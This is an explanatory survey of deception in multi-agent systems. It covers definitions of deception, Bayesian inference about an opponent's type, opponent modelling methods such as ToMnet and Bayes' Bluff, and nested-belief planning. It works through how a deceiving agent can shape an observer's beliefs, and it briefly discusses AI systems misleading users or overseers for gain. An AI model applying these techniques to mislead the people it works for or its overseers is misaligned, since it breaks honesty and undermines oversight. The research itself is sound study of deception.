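# Deception in multi-agent systems: modelling opponents' beliefs and intentions, and training agents to mislead

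## What does it take for one agent to deceive another?

Research on deception in multi-agent systems examines how one artificial agent can lead another to believe something false, and how people can build, train or catch agents that do this. A multi-agent system is any setting in which several programs or robots act in the same world and affect one another's results, such as players in a game, bidders in a market, or an intruder and the software that guards a network. Security engineers want decoys that waste an intruder's time, military planners want to conceal where troops are going, and game researchers want programs that can bluff. People who work on AI safety want to know when a system will mislead its users or overseers without being asked to.

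### Agents, policies and types

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might always turn left at a junction, or turn left seven times in ten. A reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. The designers decide what earns reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this in the standard way, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

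Most settings add partial observation, meaning that no agent sees everything. An agent has to estimate what it cannot see, and its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities. A belief in this sense can be just a row of numbers inside a program, and does not imply consciousness.

It is often most useful to estimate another agent's type, the hidden fact (such as a goal or team) that determines which policy it follows. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game built around this problem, Rescue the General. Red soldiers try to find and kill a general. Blue soldiers know where the general is and try to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. Green players are lumberjacks who score by harvesting trees, whatever happens to the general. Blue and green players see five tiles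 around them and red players see six, and only red players can see which team the others belong to. Players can't talk to each other, so a blue soldier looking for partners has to guess other players' teams, and therefore their policies, from what they do.

### How an observer guesses a type

A much smaller version of that game shows the arithmetic. An agent is either red or green, and on each turn it either approaches a target or gathers wood. A red agent approaches with probability 0.8 and gathers with probability 0.2, while a green agent approaches with probability 0.2 and gathers with probability 0.8. An observer who cannot see the agent's colour initially gives each colour a probability of 0.5.

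Bayes' rule turns an action into a new belief. Take the old probability of a type, multiply it by the probability that this type would have acted this way, and divide by the overall probability of the action:

P(red after "approach") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

P(red after "gather") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

One more number completes the example. Approaching is worth 1 to red now, and gathering is worth 0.

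| Action | Probability if red | Probability if green | Observer's probability of red afterwards | Bayes factor for red | Worth to red now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Gather | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The Bayes factor in the table is the observer's probability for a type after the action divided by its probability before. A factor above 1 means that the action helped reveal red, and a factor below 1 means that it helped conceal it. This is how Aitchison and colleagues use the term, but statisticians usually use it for the ratio of the probabilities of the same evidence under two hypotheses, which here would be 4 to 1.

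Evidence adds up over turns. Each "gather" divides the odds of red against green by four, so three in a row lower the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.2, then about 0.06, then about 0.015. Each "approach" multiplies the odds by four, so it cancels one "gather".

All of this runs on what the observer assumes about the two policies, which may differ from what the agent is really doing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) makes the assumption explicit for conversations: the listener multiplies its old belief by its own model of how the speaker behaves, and then takes whichever action has the highest expected reward under the result. Aitchison and colleagues assume that every player knows the policy of each role and is ignorant only of who has which role. That leaves an opening. If red switches to gathering on every turn, an observer who still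 works with 0.8 and 0.2 will count each load of wood as further evidence of green. (An observer who suspects the switch is harder to fool.)

The observer can also be misled when no one is trying to mislead it. When red follows its ordinary policy, it gathers on one turn in five, and on those turns the observer's probability that the agent is red drops to 0.2. The observer has reasoned correctly from the evidence but ended up further from the truth. This isn't deception, so a definition needs more than a false belief.

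### A working definition

One agent (the deceiver) deceives another (the observer) when it acts so that the observer comes to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and the deceiver gains by it.

The part of the working definition about belief comes from philosophy. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional account, that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so if the other party is not fooled, there was only an attempt. The most common objection to this account is that the false belief need not be new. Keeping someone in an error that they would otherwise have dropped also counts, and the working definition should cover it. For example, if the observer already gives red a probability of 0.2 and one "approach" would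 bring it back to 0.5, a red agent that gathers instead to prevent this is deceiving the observer just as much as one that created the error. "Acts so that" leaves open whether the deceiver must intend the result, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about this.

The traditional account does not require the deceiver to gain anything. Ştefan Sarkadi, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues), adds an ulterior goal, though he allows that the goal may be as simple as wanting the target to believe the falsehood. The US military's definition, which *WiP* (2024) quotes in a discussion of computer defence, goes further and requires the misled commanders to do something, or fail to do something, that helps the deceiver's mission. Under this definition, deceiving a general succeeds if he keeps troops at home because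 of a false story, but not if he believes the story and gives the same orders he would have given anyway.

A deceiver benefits from a false belief through the actions the victim chooses. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), the victim uses its belief to estimate the value of each available action. A false belief makes those estimates wrong, so the victim picks an action that looks good for itself but serves the deceiver. The paper measures the damage as regret, the gap between the victim's decision and that of a more sophisticated reasoner who can recognise the deception.

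In the running example, a red agent that gathers in order to look green gives up 1 point immediately. It comes out ahead only if the observer's later behaviour with a belief of 0.2, rather than 0.8, is worth more than 1 point to red. If the observer never reacts, red loses the point and gains nothing. The stakes are larger in Rescue the General, where red gets 10 points for killing the general, but a red soldier who heads straight for the general in front of armed blue players may be killed first.

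Requiring that the deceiver gain something also helps to separate deception from error. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement to distinguish deception from hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce made-up content. If a model invents a citation because it lacks information, that is a mistake. Under the paper's account, false output of this kind becomes deception when it recurs reliably because what people do after believing it benefits the system. Red's one accidental load of wood in five is a mistake in this sense.

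### Lying in words and misleading by action

Either lying or deceiving can occur without the other, although everyday talk treats them as nearly the same. Mahon's traditional definition of a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The other person need not believe the statement, and it need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, convinced that the man is somewhere else. The prisoner lied, but he deceived nobody about where his comrade was, because the comrade happened to be in the cemetery, where the guards arrested him.

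An agent can deceive another without making a statement, or by making a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first case with an example from Kant, in which someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In another of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for a fortnight. Her reply is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before.

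Red's wood-gathering resembles the packed bag. The wood is real, red has said nothing, and only the observer's conclusion is false. In a game without speech, this is the only kind of deception possible. Adding speech would not change the calculation, because under Bayes' rule a sentence is evidence like any other action, and its weight depends on how often each type would produce it. If red and green are equally likely to announce "I am green", the announcement leaves the observer's belief at 0.5. Gathering wood is persuasive because the observer assumes that red seldom does it.

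### Showing the false and hiding the true

The military strategists Bell and Whaley, whose theory Liu and colleagues adopt, held that a deceiver can distort another's picture of reality in two ways. They can show the false, by making a wrong hypothesis look likely, or hide the true, by keeping the right hypothesis from standing out. The technical terms are simulation and dissimulation. *Deep Down the Rabbit Hole* (2021), a work on computer security, lists mimicking, inventing and decoying as ways to show the false, and masking, repackaging and dazzling as ways to hide the true. For example, a honeypot shows the false by posing as a worthwhile target to attract intruders, while obfuscated software hides the true.

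*Explicability?* (2018) uses the two Latin names the other way round. It also puts the distinction in terms of an observer's probabilities. An agent shows the false when a decoy goal looks strictly more likely than the real one, and it hides the true when several goals remain possible. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second case with an escort driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes mediocre progress towards all of them, so someone watching the car learns little about where it will stop.

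Red can show the observer something false by gathering on every turn, which drives the observer's probability that it is red down to 0.2 and below but earns no points. Red can instead hide the truth by alternating between gathering and approaching, which brings the observer back to 0.5 every second turn and still earns 1 point every two turns. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) divides deception more finely, into three kinds. "Targeted" deception leads the observer to a particular wrong goal, "equivocal" deception makes the real goal and a chosen false one seem equally likely, and "diversionary" deception requires only that the observer be wrong in some way. The running example has just two types and therefore only one wrong answer, so targeted and diversionary deception are the same there, and equivocal deception means holding the observer at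 0.5.

The two methods overlap. *Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of conjurors' misdirection, proves that anyone who makes a falsehood appear true also conceals the truth. For example, an observer's belief in green cannot rise to 0.8 unless their belief in red falls to 0.2. But concealing the truth does not always make a falsehood appear true, since an observer at 0.5 can no longer tell that red is correct but has no more reason to believe green.

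It is disputed whether hiding the true counts as deception. Mahon points out that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who has no idea which city is the capital of Estonia does not believe that it is Riga. On this view, an observer whose probability of red stays at 0.5 is ignorant but has not been deceived. Other philosophers call such cases negative deception, and most computer scientists also count them as deception. One reason to count them is that hiding the true often sustains a false belief that the other party already holds. In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), the defender of a system asserts nothing and lets the attacker go on supposing that no hidden opponent controls the environment. Another reason is that beliefs come in degrees. A red agent following its ordinary policy would raise the observer's probability of red to 0.68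 on average after one turn (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A red agent that holds the probability at 0.5 keeps the observer further from the truth than undisguised behaviour would have. It is reasonable to call this deception when the agent does it for gain.

### What a deceiver needs

A deceiver needs a reason to mislead, and it must predict how the observer will interpret an action and what the observer will do next. Red's reason is a later gain that makes up for the point it loses by gathering.

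A deceiver can easily mispredict how an observer will interpret its actions. If the observer thinks that red and green gather equally often, gathering does not change its belief, and red's effort is wasted. Liu and colleagues stress that such predictions are unreliable because the observer may be naive, alert to deception, or somewhere in between. A plan that is optimal against an assumed observer is optimal in reality only if the real observer reasons as assumed, which they consider unlikely. Sarkadi nevertheless considers some model of the target's mind indispensable, and that model must include the target's belief about the deceiver.

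Red also has to account for how the observer will respond. Suppose the observer guards the target as long as its probability that the agent is red is above 0.1. After one load of wood the probability is 0.2, so the observer stays, and red has lost a point without gaining access. After the second load the probability is about 0.06 and the observer leaves, so red has given up 2 points in total to gain access. A red agent that misjudged the threshold would have either stopped too early or chopped wood for longer than necessary.

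In some systems, a programmer writes these three ingredients in by hand. In others, the agent computes them from a model of the observer as it acts. In the rest, training produces a policy that behaves as if it had them, because that behaviour earned reward.

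## How does an agent infer what another will do, wants or believes?

A red agent deciding how long to chop wood has to predict when the observer will stop guarding the target, and the observer has to work out whether the agent is red. Both need an opponent model. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) define such a model broadly as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, which may concern its next action, goal, beliefs or general style of play. Their survey sorts the field into seven families of methods, including one for beliefs about beliefs, which the next section covers. The four families described here differ mainly in what the modelling agent must know in advance and how much it must see.

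### Counting actions

The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The modeller assumes that the other agent picks each action with a fixed probability, and estimates that probability from past frequencies. If an agent has approached the target on three turns out of four, the estimate is 0.75. Four turns are little evidence, so many modellers start from imaginary counts, known as a Dirichlet prior. With two imaginary observations of each action, the same four turns give an estimate of 5/8, or 0.625.

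Counting requires no knowledge of the other agent's goals, but it misses any pattern in the order of actions. If red strictly alternates between approaching and gathering, a simple count puts the chance of each action at one half on every turn. A modeller that keeps separate counts for what follows "approach" and what follows "gather" will soon predict every move. This method needs more memory and data, because a model that looks back over n observations with m possible values each may need up to mⁿ separate sets of counts. Looking back ten turns in a two-action game can require up to 1,024 sets. The modeller therefore has to look back far enough to catch the pattern, but not so far that it learns too slowly to be useful.

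### Choosing among known types

A modeller that already has a list of candidate policies can learn much faster, because it only has to find out which one it is facing. The observer in the running example did this with two types. For any number of types and actions the rule is:

P(type after the actions) ∝ P(type before) × P(first action | type) × P(second action | type) × …

As with two types, the modeller then divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the list also includes a scout, who approaches on half of all turns, and the modeller starts by giving all three types equal probability.

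| Observed action | Red (approaches with probability 0.8) | Scout (0.5) | Green (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Approach | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Approach | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Gather | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Approach | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

To predict the next action, the modeller averages the three policies using the last row as weights, which gives "approach" a probability of about 0.67. After four observations, the modeller has nearly ruled out green but has not distinguished red from the scout.

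The method can go badly wrong when the true policy is not on the list. With the strictly alternating red agent from before, each pair of actions multiplies the scout's weight by 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and the weights of red and green by 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2). The scout's probability therefore rises to 0.55 after 4 actions and 0.98 after 20. The modeller is then almost certain that it faces a scout who acts at random, although it faces a red agent whose every move it could have predicted. As Albrecht and Stone point out, these probabilities only rank the listed types against each other, so the modeller cannot use them to detect that the whole list is wrong.

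The error may not matter if some listed type is close enough to the truth. The survey describes 2011 experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which a type-based agent played a pursuit game well without its partners' true types on its list, as long as the list included similar ones. A modeller can also test the type it considers most likely by comparing the action frequencies that the type predicts with those of recent turns. This test would miss the alternating agent, which approaches exactly as often as a scout does. A test on pairs of consecutive actions would detect it quickly, but someone has to think of running it, and when a type fails a test, the result does not show how to repair the model.

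### Labels and goals

Classification, the third family, predicts a label rather than an action. Weber and Mateas (2009) collected recordings of expert games of StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build armies, and tagged each with one of six strategies. They trained standard machine-learning programs to predict the tag from when a player first built each kind of unit. A program that recognises the strategy can respond with a prepared counter-strategy. Designers usually train the classifier before play begins and cannot easily update it during a game, so a player who uses a seventh strategy still gets one of the six labels.

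Plan recognition, the fourth family, infers an agent's goal from a series of its actions. Some methods compare the actions with a library of known plans. Others work out a sensible plan for each possible goal and favour the goals whose plans fit what the agent has done. Most of the methods that Albrecht and Stone reviewed assume that the agent does not know it is being watched. A deceiver usually knows, and a later section covers agents that choose their path accordingly.

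### Bayes' Bluff: modelling an opponent whose cards stay hidden

In the running example, the observer sees every action and knows what each type would do, but a poker player does not know the opponent's strategy and often never learns which cards the opponent held. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012, originally from 2005) applies the Bayesian rule to this problem in two-player hold'em. Each player has private cards, both share some public cards, and they take turns to fold, call or raise. The players reveal their cards in a showdown only if nobody folds, so the modeller does not see the opponent's cards when a hand ends in a fold.

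An opponent's strategy gives the probability of each action, given the opponent's cards and the betting history. After a showdown, the modeller knows the cards, so it multiplies the probabilities that a candidate strategy gives to the actions the opponent took with those cards. After a fold, it does this calculation for every set of cards the opponent could have held and adds the results. The candidate strategy's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the figures for all hands played.

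A simplified example shows how much information a modeller loses by folding. Suppose that half of all hands are strong, that an honest player raises with every strong hand and no weak ones, and that a bluffer also raises with half of the weak ones. The honest player raises 50% of the time and the bluffer 75%. If the modeller folds to a raise, its only evidence is the raise itself, which favours the bluffer by just 3 to 2. If it calls and sees a weak hand, it knows that the opponent is the bluffer.

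Southey and colleagues tried three ways of using the result. The Bayesian best response maximises expected winnings over all the opponent's possible strategies, weighted by their probability. The second picks the most probable strategy and plays the best response to it. Thompson's response, named after a statistical method from 1933, draws one strategy at random, in proportion to its probability, and plays the best response to that, so the player keeps exploring less likely possibilities. Exact calculation required too much computation, so the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior at the start of each match and considered only those.

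The researchers ran most of their tests on Leduc hold'em, a small six-card game they had designed for research, and averaged the results over 1,000 matches of 200 hands each. All three Bayesian players won more than Frequentist, an existing program that relied on observed frequencies, against opponents drawn from the same prior. The researchers acknowledge that this was the most favourable test possible for a Bayesian player. Against an equilibrium player, whom nobody can beat on average, the three behaved almost identically, because one of the 1,000 sampled strategies came to dominate the others in fewer than 20 hands. The prior fitted this opponent poorly, so the players quickly became confident in what was probably a wrong model, just as the observer did with the scout. In full Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states, the team used a prior designed by an expert and tested only Thompson's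 response, which did about as well as Frequentist, with a small advantage late in the matches.

Frequentist could wrongly estimate that its opponent always held a winning hand in certain situations, and a deceiver could exploit this. Frequentist would then fold in those situations and never see the cards it needed to correct the estimate.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Both counting and type-based inference can predict actions without asking why an agent takes them. Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented in 2011, treats actions as the result of what an agent wants and what it believes. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others.) The modeller considers every combination of a belief and a desire, works out how an agent with that combination would plan, and then uses Bayes'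 rule to ask which combination best explains the actions:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The planning model usually allows for some error in the agent's choices. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for walking routes in one of the methods it compares. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(−β × distance left to the goal), where β sets how strictly the agent minimises distance. If the agent chooses between a step that leaves a distance of 3 and one that leaves 5, it takes the better step with probability 0.88 when β = 1 and 0.98 when β = 2.

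A variant of the running example shows why the modeller should infer beliefs and desires together. A general is hiding in the south, where the wood is also found, and an agent walks north. Red agents want the general and green agents want wood. The modeller thinks the agent is equally likely to be red or green, and that any agent has a 0.3 chance of wrongly believing the general is in the north. A red agent with this false belief walks north with probability 0.9, and any other agent with probability 0.1.

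| Desire and belief | Before the agent moves | After it walks north |
|---|---|---|
| Red, thinks the general is in the north | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Red, thinks the general is in the south | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Green, thinks the general is in the north | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Green, thinks the general is in the south | 0.35 | 0.16 |

One step has raised the probability that the agent is red from 0.5 to 0.77, and the probability that it is wrong about where the general is from 0.3 to 0.68. A modeller who assumed that everyone knew the general's location would have learned nothing from the step, because agents of either colour would be equally unlikely to walk north.

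This approach represents beliefs and desires explicitly, so a deceiver could use it to predict what a victim would do if it believed something else. Doering and colleagues stress the disadvantage that someone has to specify by hand how the world works, what agents value and how reliably they pursue it. A deceiver can also exploit the assumption that agents act rationally. If red gives up a point to chop wood, a modeller that expects agents to act on their immediate desires will conclude that red wants wood.

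### ToMnet: learning to model agents by watching them

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-built planner with ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict other agents from their recorded movements in small grid mazes. Its "character net" condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and its "mental state net" does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A "prediction net" combines both with the current state of the maze to predict the agent's next action, which object it will pick up and where it will go. The researchers trained the whole network on many different agents so that it learned what agents generally do and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

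For agents that acted at random, each with its own fixed action probabilities, ToMnet's predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference. For goal-seeking agents, a single past episode was often informative. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted only that it would take a nearby one again, because the agent could have chosen the object for being close as well as for being the one it preferred.

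The part most relevant to deception is the false-belief test, which adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In the original, someone leaves an object in one place, another person moves it unseen, and the child has to say where the owner will look. In the maze version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit a marked square before returning for it. The objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached that square. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, while ToMnet could see the whole maze. Agents were much less likely to head back towards the old location if the swap happened in view, but a swap out of view made no difference. ToMnet predicted both patterns, though over the full range of mazes it overestimated how much distant, unseen changes would affect the agents. A deceiver with such a model could move an object out of its victim's sight and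 predict where the victim would go.

It is disputed whether ToMnet represents beliefs. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a variant, ToMnet-N, predicted movements accurately, but attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. This objection is weaker for the original network, which made qualitatively the same predictions when trained without swaps. The original could still have passed much of the test by learning that nearby changes affect an agent and distant ones do not, although it also had to infer how far different agents could see, which a single fixed distance would not explain. In familiar mazes, such a shortcut predicts as well as a real model of belief, but it may fail when a victim's false belief has some other cause.

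Rabinowitz and colleagues later trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly, but this required the agents' own reports of their beliefs, which real opponents do not supply. The team also left adversarial agents to future work, so the experiments do not show how ToMnet would perform against an agent trying to mislead it.

### What the 2026 work adds

Doering and colleagues combine the explicit beliefs and desires of the Bayesian approach with a network that learns from trajectories. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has stable preferences, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. One part of the network estimates the preferences and another estimates the beliefs. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and a summary of the current walk, so the researchers can change an estimated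 belief and see how the prediction changes.

Halfway through a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a Bayesian planner that had the correct rule of movement built in. By the end of the walk, the planner was far more accurate, at 93.1% to the network's 55.6%. The network did fairly well on combinations of false beliefs that were not in its training data, reaching 51.9% at the end of the walk, compared with 43.6% for a similar network without the restricted input.

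It was much worse at identifying false beliefs. Its overall accuracy of 76% is misleading, because most places are open and most pedestrians know it. On places that pedestrians wrongly thought closed, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was about 33%. Removing the belief part changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point. Editing the estimates had the expected direct effects. Giving a pedestrian a taste for food made places to eat more likely destinations, and marking a place as closed made it a less likely one. But the probability taken from the closed place did not reliably move to similar places nearby.

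The ability to edit beliefs is the most useful advance for a would-be deceiver, who can use it to compare the likely effects of several false beliefs before trying to create one. The method depends on a fixed list of possible beliefs and on a simulator that supplies the actual beliefs for training. It also assumes that people walk more or less directly to where they want to go. Doering and colleagues note that adversarial routes would break the link between behaviour and intention that the method relies on.

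### Teaching the modeller a false pattern

Most of these methods work best when the opponent's behaviour does not change. Southey and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume a fixed opponent but did so anyway, because modelling opponents who learn, and deceiving them, is difficult even in very small games. In the two-type example, an observer who has seen ten loads of wood gives odds of about a million to one that the agent is green. Red could then approach ten times before the odds returned to even. Giving recent actions more weight would reveal a change in behaviour sooner but also make false impressions easier to create. After seeing three loads of wood, an observer who remembers only the last three turns has forgotten everything red did before.

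An opponent can deliberately exploit an observer that predicts from past behaviour. Suppose that on each turn red chooses one of two gates and the observer guards one. The observer wins a point from red if it guards the gate red chose, and loses a point to red otherwise. In equilibrium both choose at random, and neither gains on average. Now suppose that the observer always guards the gate red has used more often. Red can go left three times, losing at most 3 points, and then win by going right on a turn worth 10 points. The observer counted red's choices accurately, but it assumed that red would keep behaving the same way and acted on that assumption with full confidence.

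*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicts that agents with better opponent models will generally manipulate simpler ones. In one of its examples, sophisticated financial traders make real trades to trick others into buying or selling, then profit from the change in price. The paper also distinguishes giving a learner false evidence from filtering the true evidence it sees, and notes that filtering can have similar effects where fabrication is impossible. A poker player who goes to a showdown only with strong hands would be filtering the evidence that opponents see.

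### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

A modeller can protect itself by acting only partly on its model. In the gate game, suppose the observer's model predicts that red goes left 90% of the time.

| Observer's chance of guarding left | Average gain per turn if the model is right | Average loss per turn if red always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
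| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A strategy is ε-safe if, whatever the opponent does, it does at most ε worse on average than the equilibrium guarantees. An observer that accepts ε = 0.20 can guard the left gate 60% of the time. If its model of the opponent is right, it then earns 0.16 a turn when it could have earned 0.80, so it gives up four-fifths of the possible gain to limit its losses in case the model is wrong.

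A restricted Nash response makes the same kind of compromise in a different way. The modeller assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the best possible reply to the modeller. It then chooses its own best strategy against this mixture. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) cites a proof that the result is always the best ε-safe response to the model for some value of ε. The paper also notes that in repeated two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a modeller can vary ε, and so how much risk it takes, from round to round and still guarantee its safety.

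*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a check before the agent acts. The agent builds a cautious model from the evidence so far, computes a response, and calculates how much that response would lose to the best possible opponent in the original game. The limit on its losses therefore no longer depends on whether the model is right. Red can still deceive the observer into believing that red prefers the left gate, but the observer now loses less by acting on that belief.

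These guarantees were developed for two-player games with directly opposed interests. Hidden-role games have more players, some of whom share a goal, so a player who hedges against everyone also hedges against its own teammates. *Safe Equilibrium* proposes a broader version for games with several players or partly shared interests.

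## How do agents reason about what others believe about them?

To mislead an observer, a deceiver has to predict what the observer believes about it and how its next action will change that belief. A belief about another agent's belief is called a nested belief.

### Adding a second turn to the running example

Suppose red and the observer play for two turns. On the first turn, red gets 1 point for approaching and nothing for gathering, as before. On the second, red gets 2 points if the observer then thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be red, because an observer who thinks the agent is green leaves the target unguarded.

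A red agent that ignores the observer's beliefs compares 1 point for approaching with none for gathering, so it approaches. The observer's probability of red rises to 0.8, the observer stays on guard, and red finishes with 1 point. A red agent that models the observer's update predicts that gathering will lower the probability to 0.2. It gathers, wins the 2 points on the second turn and finishes with 2. This agent misleads the observer because doing so gives the highest total score, not because it is rewarded for deception itself.

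The same calculation shows when deception is not worth the trouble.

| Observer's initial probability of red | Red's total if it approaches first | Red's total if it gathers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

If the observer's belief starts at 0.1, seeing red approach raises it only to about 0.31, so red can collect both prizes without hiding anything. If it starts at 0.9, seeing red gather a load of wood lowers it only to about 0.69, so the disguise fails. Gathering first helps red only if the observer's belief starts between 0.2 and 0.8.

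Red usually doesn't know where the observer starts, so it needs probabilities for that too. If red gives a 70% chance to a starting point of 0.5 and a 30% chance to 0.9, gathering first is worth 1.4 points on average (0.7 × 2) and approaching first is worth 1. If the chances were reversed, gathering first would be worth only 0.6, so red should approach first.

### From recursive modelling to the interactive POMDP

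In the 1990s, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed an early version of this reasoning, the recursive modelling method. An agent predicts another's choice by considering what the other expects the first agent to do, which may depend on what the other thinks the first agent expects, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, and one stopping point is a "no-information" model, which gives each possible action the same probability.

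For example, suppose that in the gate game from the previous section, the left gate is worth 3 points to red if unguarded, and the right gate is worth 1. An observer with a no-information model of red thinks red is equally likely to choose either gate, so it guards the left, where it has more to lose. A red agent that predicts this goes right and gets 1 point. If the observer models that red agent, it guards the right gate, and a red agent that models this observer goes left and gets 3 points.

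The gate example involves a single choice, but the two-turn example also requires a rule for revising beliefs after each action and a way to plan ahead. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) adds both. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning under uncertainty. A POMDP has the states, actions and rewards described earlier, plus the probability of each observation the agent might receive. Any other agents appear only as noise with fixed probabilities, so the planner cannot learn anything about them.

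An interactive POMDP changes what counts as a state. Each interactive state is a pair:

interactive state = (physical state of the world, model of the other agent)

The planner's belief is a probability distribution over such pairs. Some models of the other agent, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call subintentional, are simple rules such as the no-information model or fictitious play. In an intentional model, the other agent has a belief and a reward, and chooses rationally. The nesting arises because that belief can itself cover interactive states. In the two-turn example, red's model of the observer has to include the probability the observer currently assigns to red.

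The framework also assumes that no agent can directly see or change another's model. To get the observer's belief to 0.2, Red has to carry wood where the observer will see it and change its own belief.

An agent could never finish computing infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a finite number of levels, built from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, which include subintentional models. A level-2 agent adds beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

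### Updating a nested belief

After each turn, the planner has to ask what the other agent probably did, how the world changed, what the other agent probably saw, and how that changed the other agent's mind. For a planner *i* and another agent *j*, the rule is:

new belief in (s′, m′) ∝ Σ old belief in (s, m) × P(j's action | m) × P(s′ | s, both actions) × P(i's observation | s′, both actions) × P(m becomes m′)

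Here *s* and *m* are the old physical state and the old model of *j*, *s′* and *m′* are the new ones, and the sum runs over all old pairs and all of *j*'s possible actions. The last factor distinguishes the rule from an ordinary belief update. To calculate it, *i* works out how each observation *j* might have made would have changed *j*'s belief.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. It can also hear, imperfectly, whether the other agent has opened a door. Once a door has been opened, the tiger's position is random again.

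Suppose agent A has no idea where the tiger is and knows that B has no idea either. B's best choice is then to listen. A also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creaking door, which raises A's probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. A did not hear what B heard, but both growls depend on where the tiger is, so A can estimate B's belief.

| Tiger's position | B's probability that the tiger is on the left | A's probability of this combination |
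|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.13 |

A now thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that B also believes the tiger is on the left. This helps A predict whether B will open a door. In a version where A initially knows nothing about B's beliefs, it predicts after one turn that B will listen with probability 0.97. A planner that treats B as noise stays at 0.8. Modelling B's beliefs doesn't change A's expected reward in a one-turn game, but increases it over two or three turns.

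A cannot deceive B about itself in this example because B is a level-0 agent, which has beliefs about the tiger but none about A that A could falsify. The observer in the running example has beliefs about red, so it is a level-1 agent, and red must be a level-2 agent to predict those beliefs.

### Why the calculation is expensive

To predict an intentional model, the planner must solve that model's own planning problem, which contains further models to solve. If there are at most M models at each level and l levels, the number of problems grows in proportion to Mˡ. Ten models and three levels give roughly 1,000 planning problems. Each can be very hard by itself, because the general problem is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of turns, meaning that no one knows an efficient general method, and undecidable when the number of turns is unlimited.

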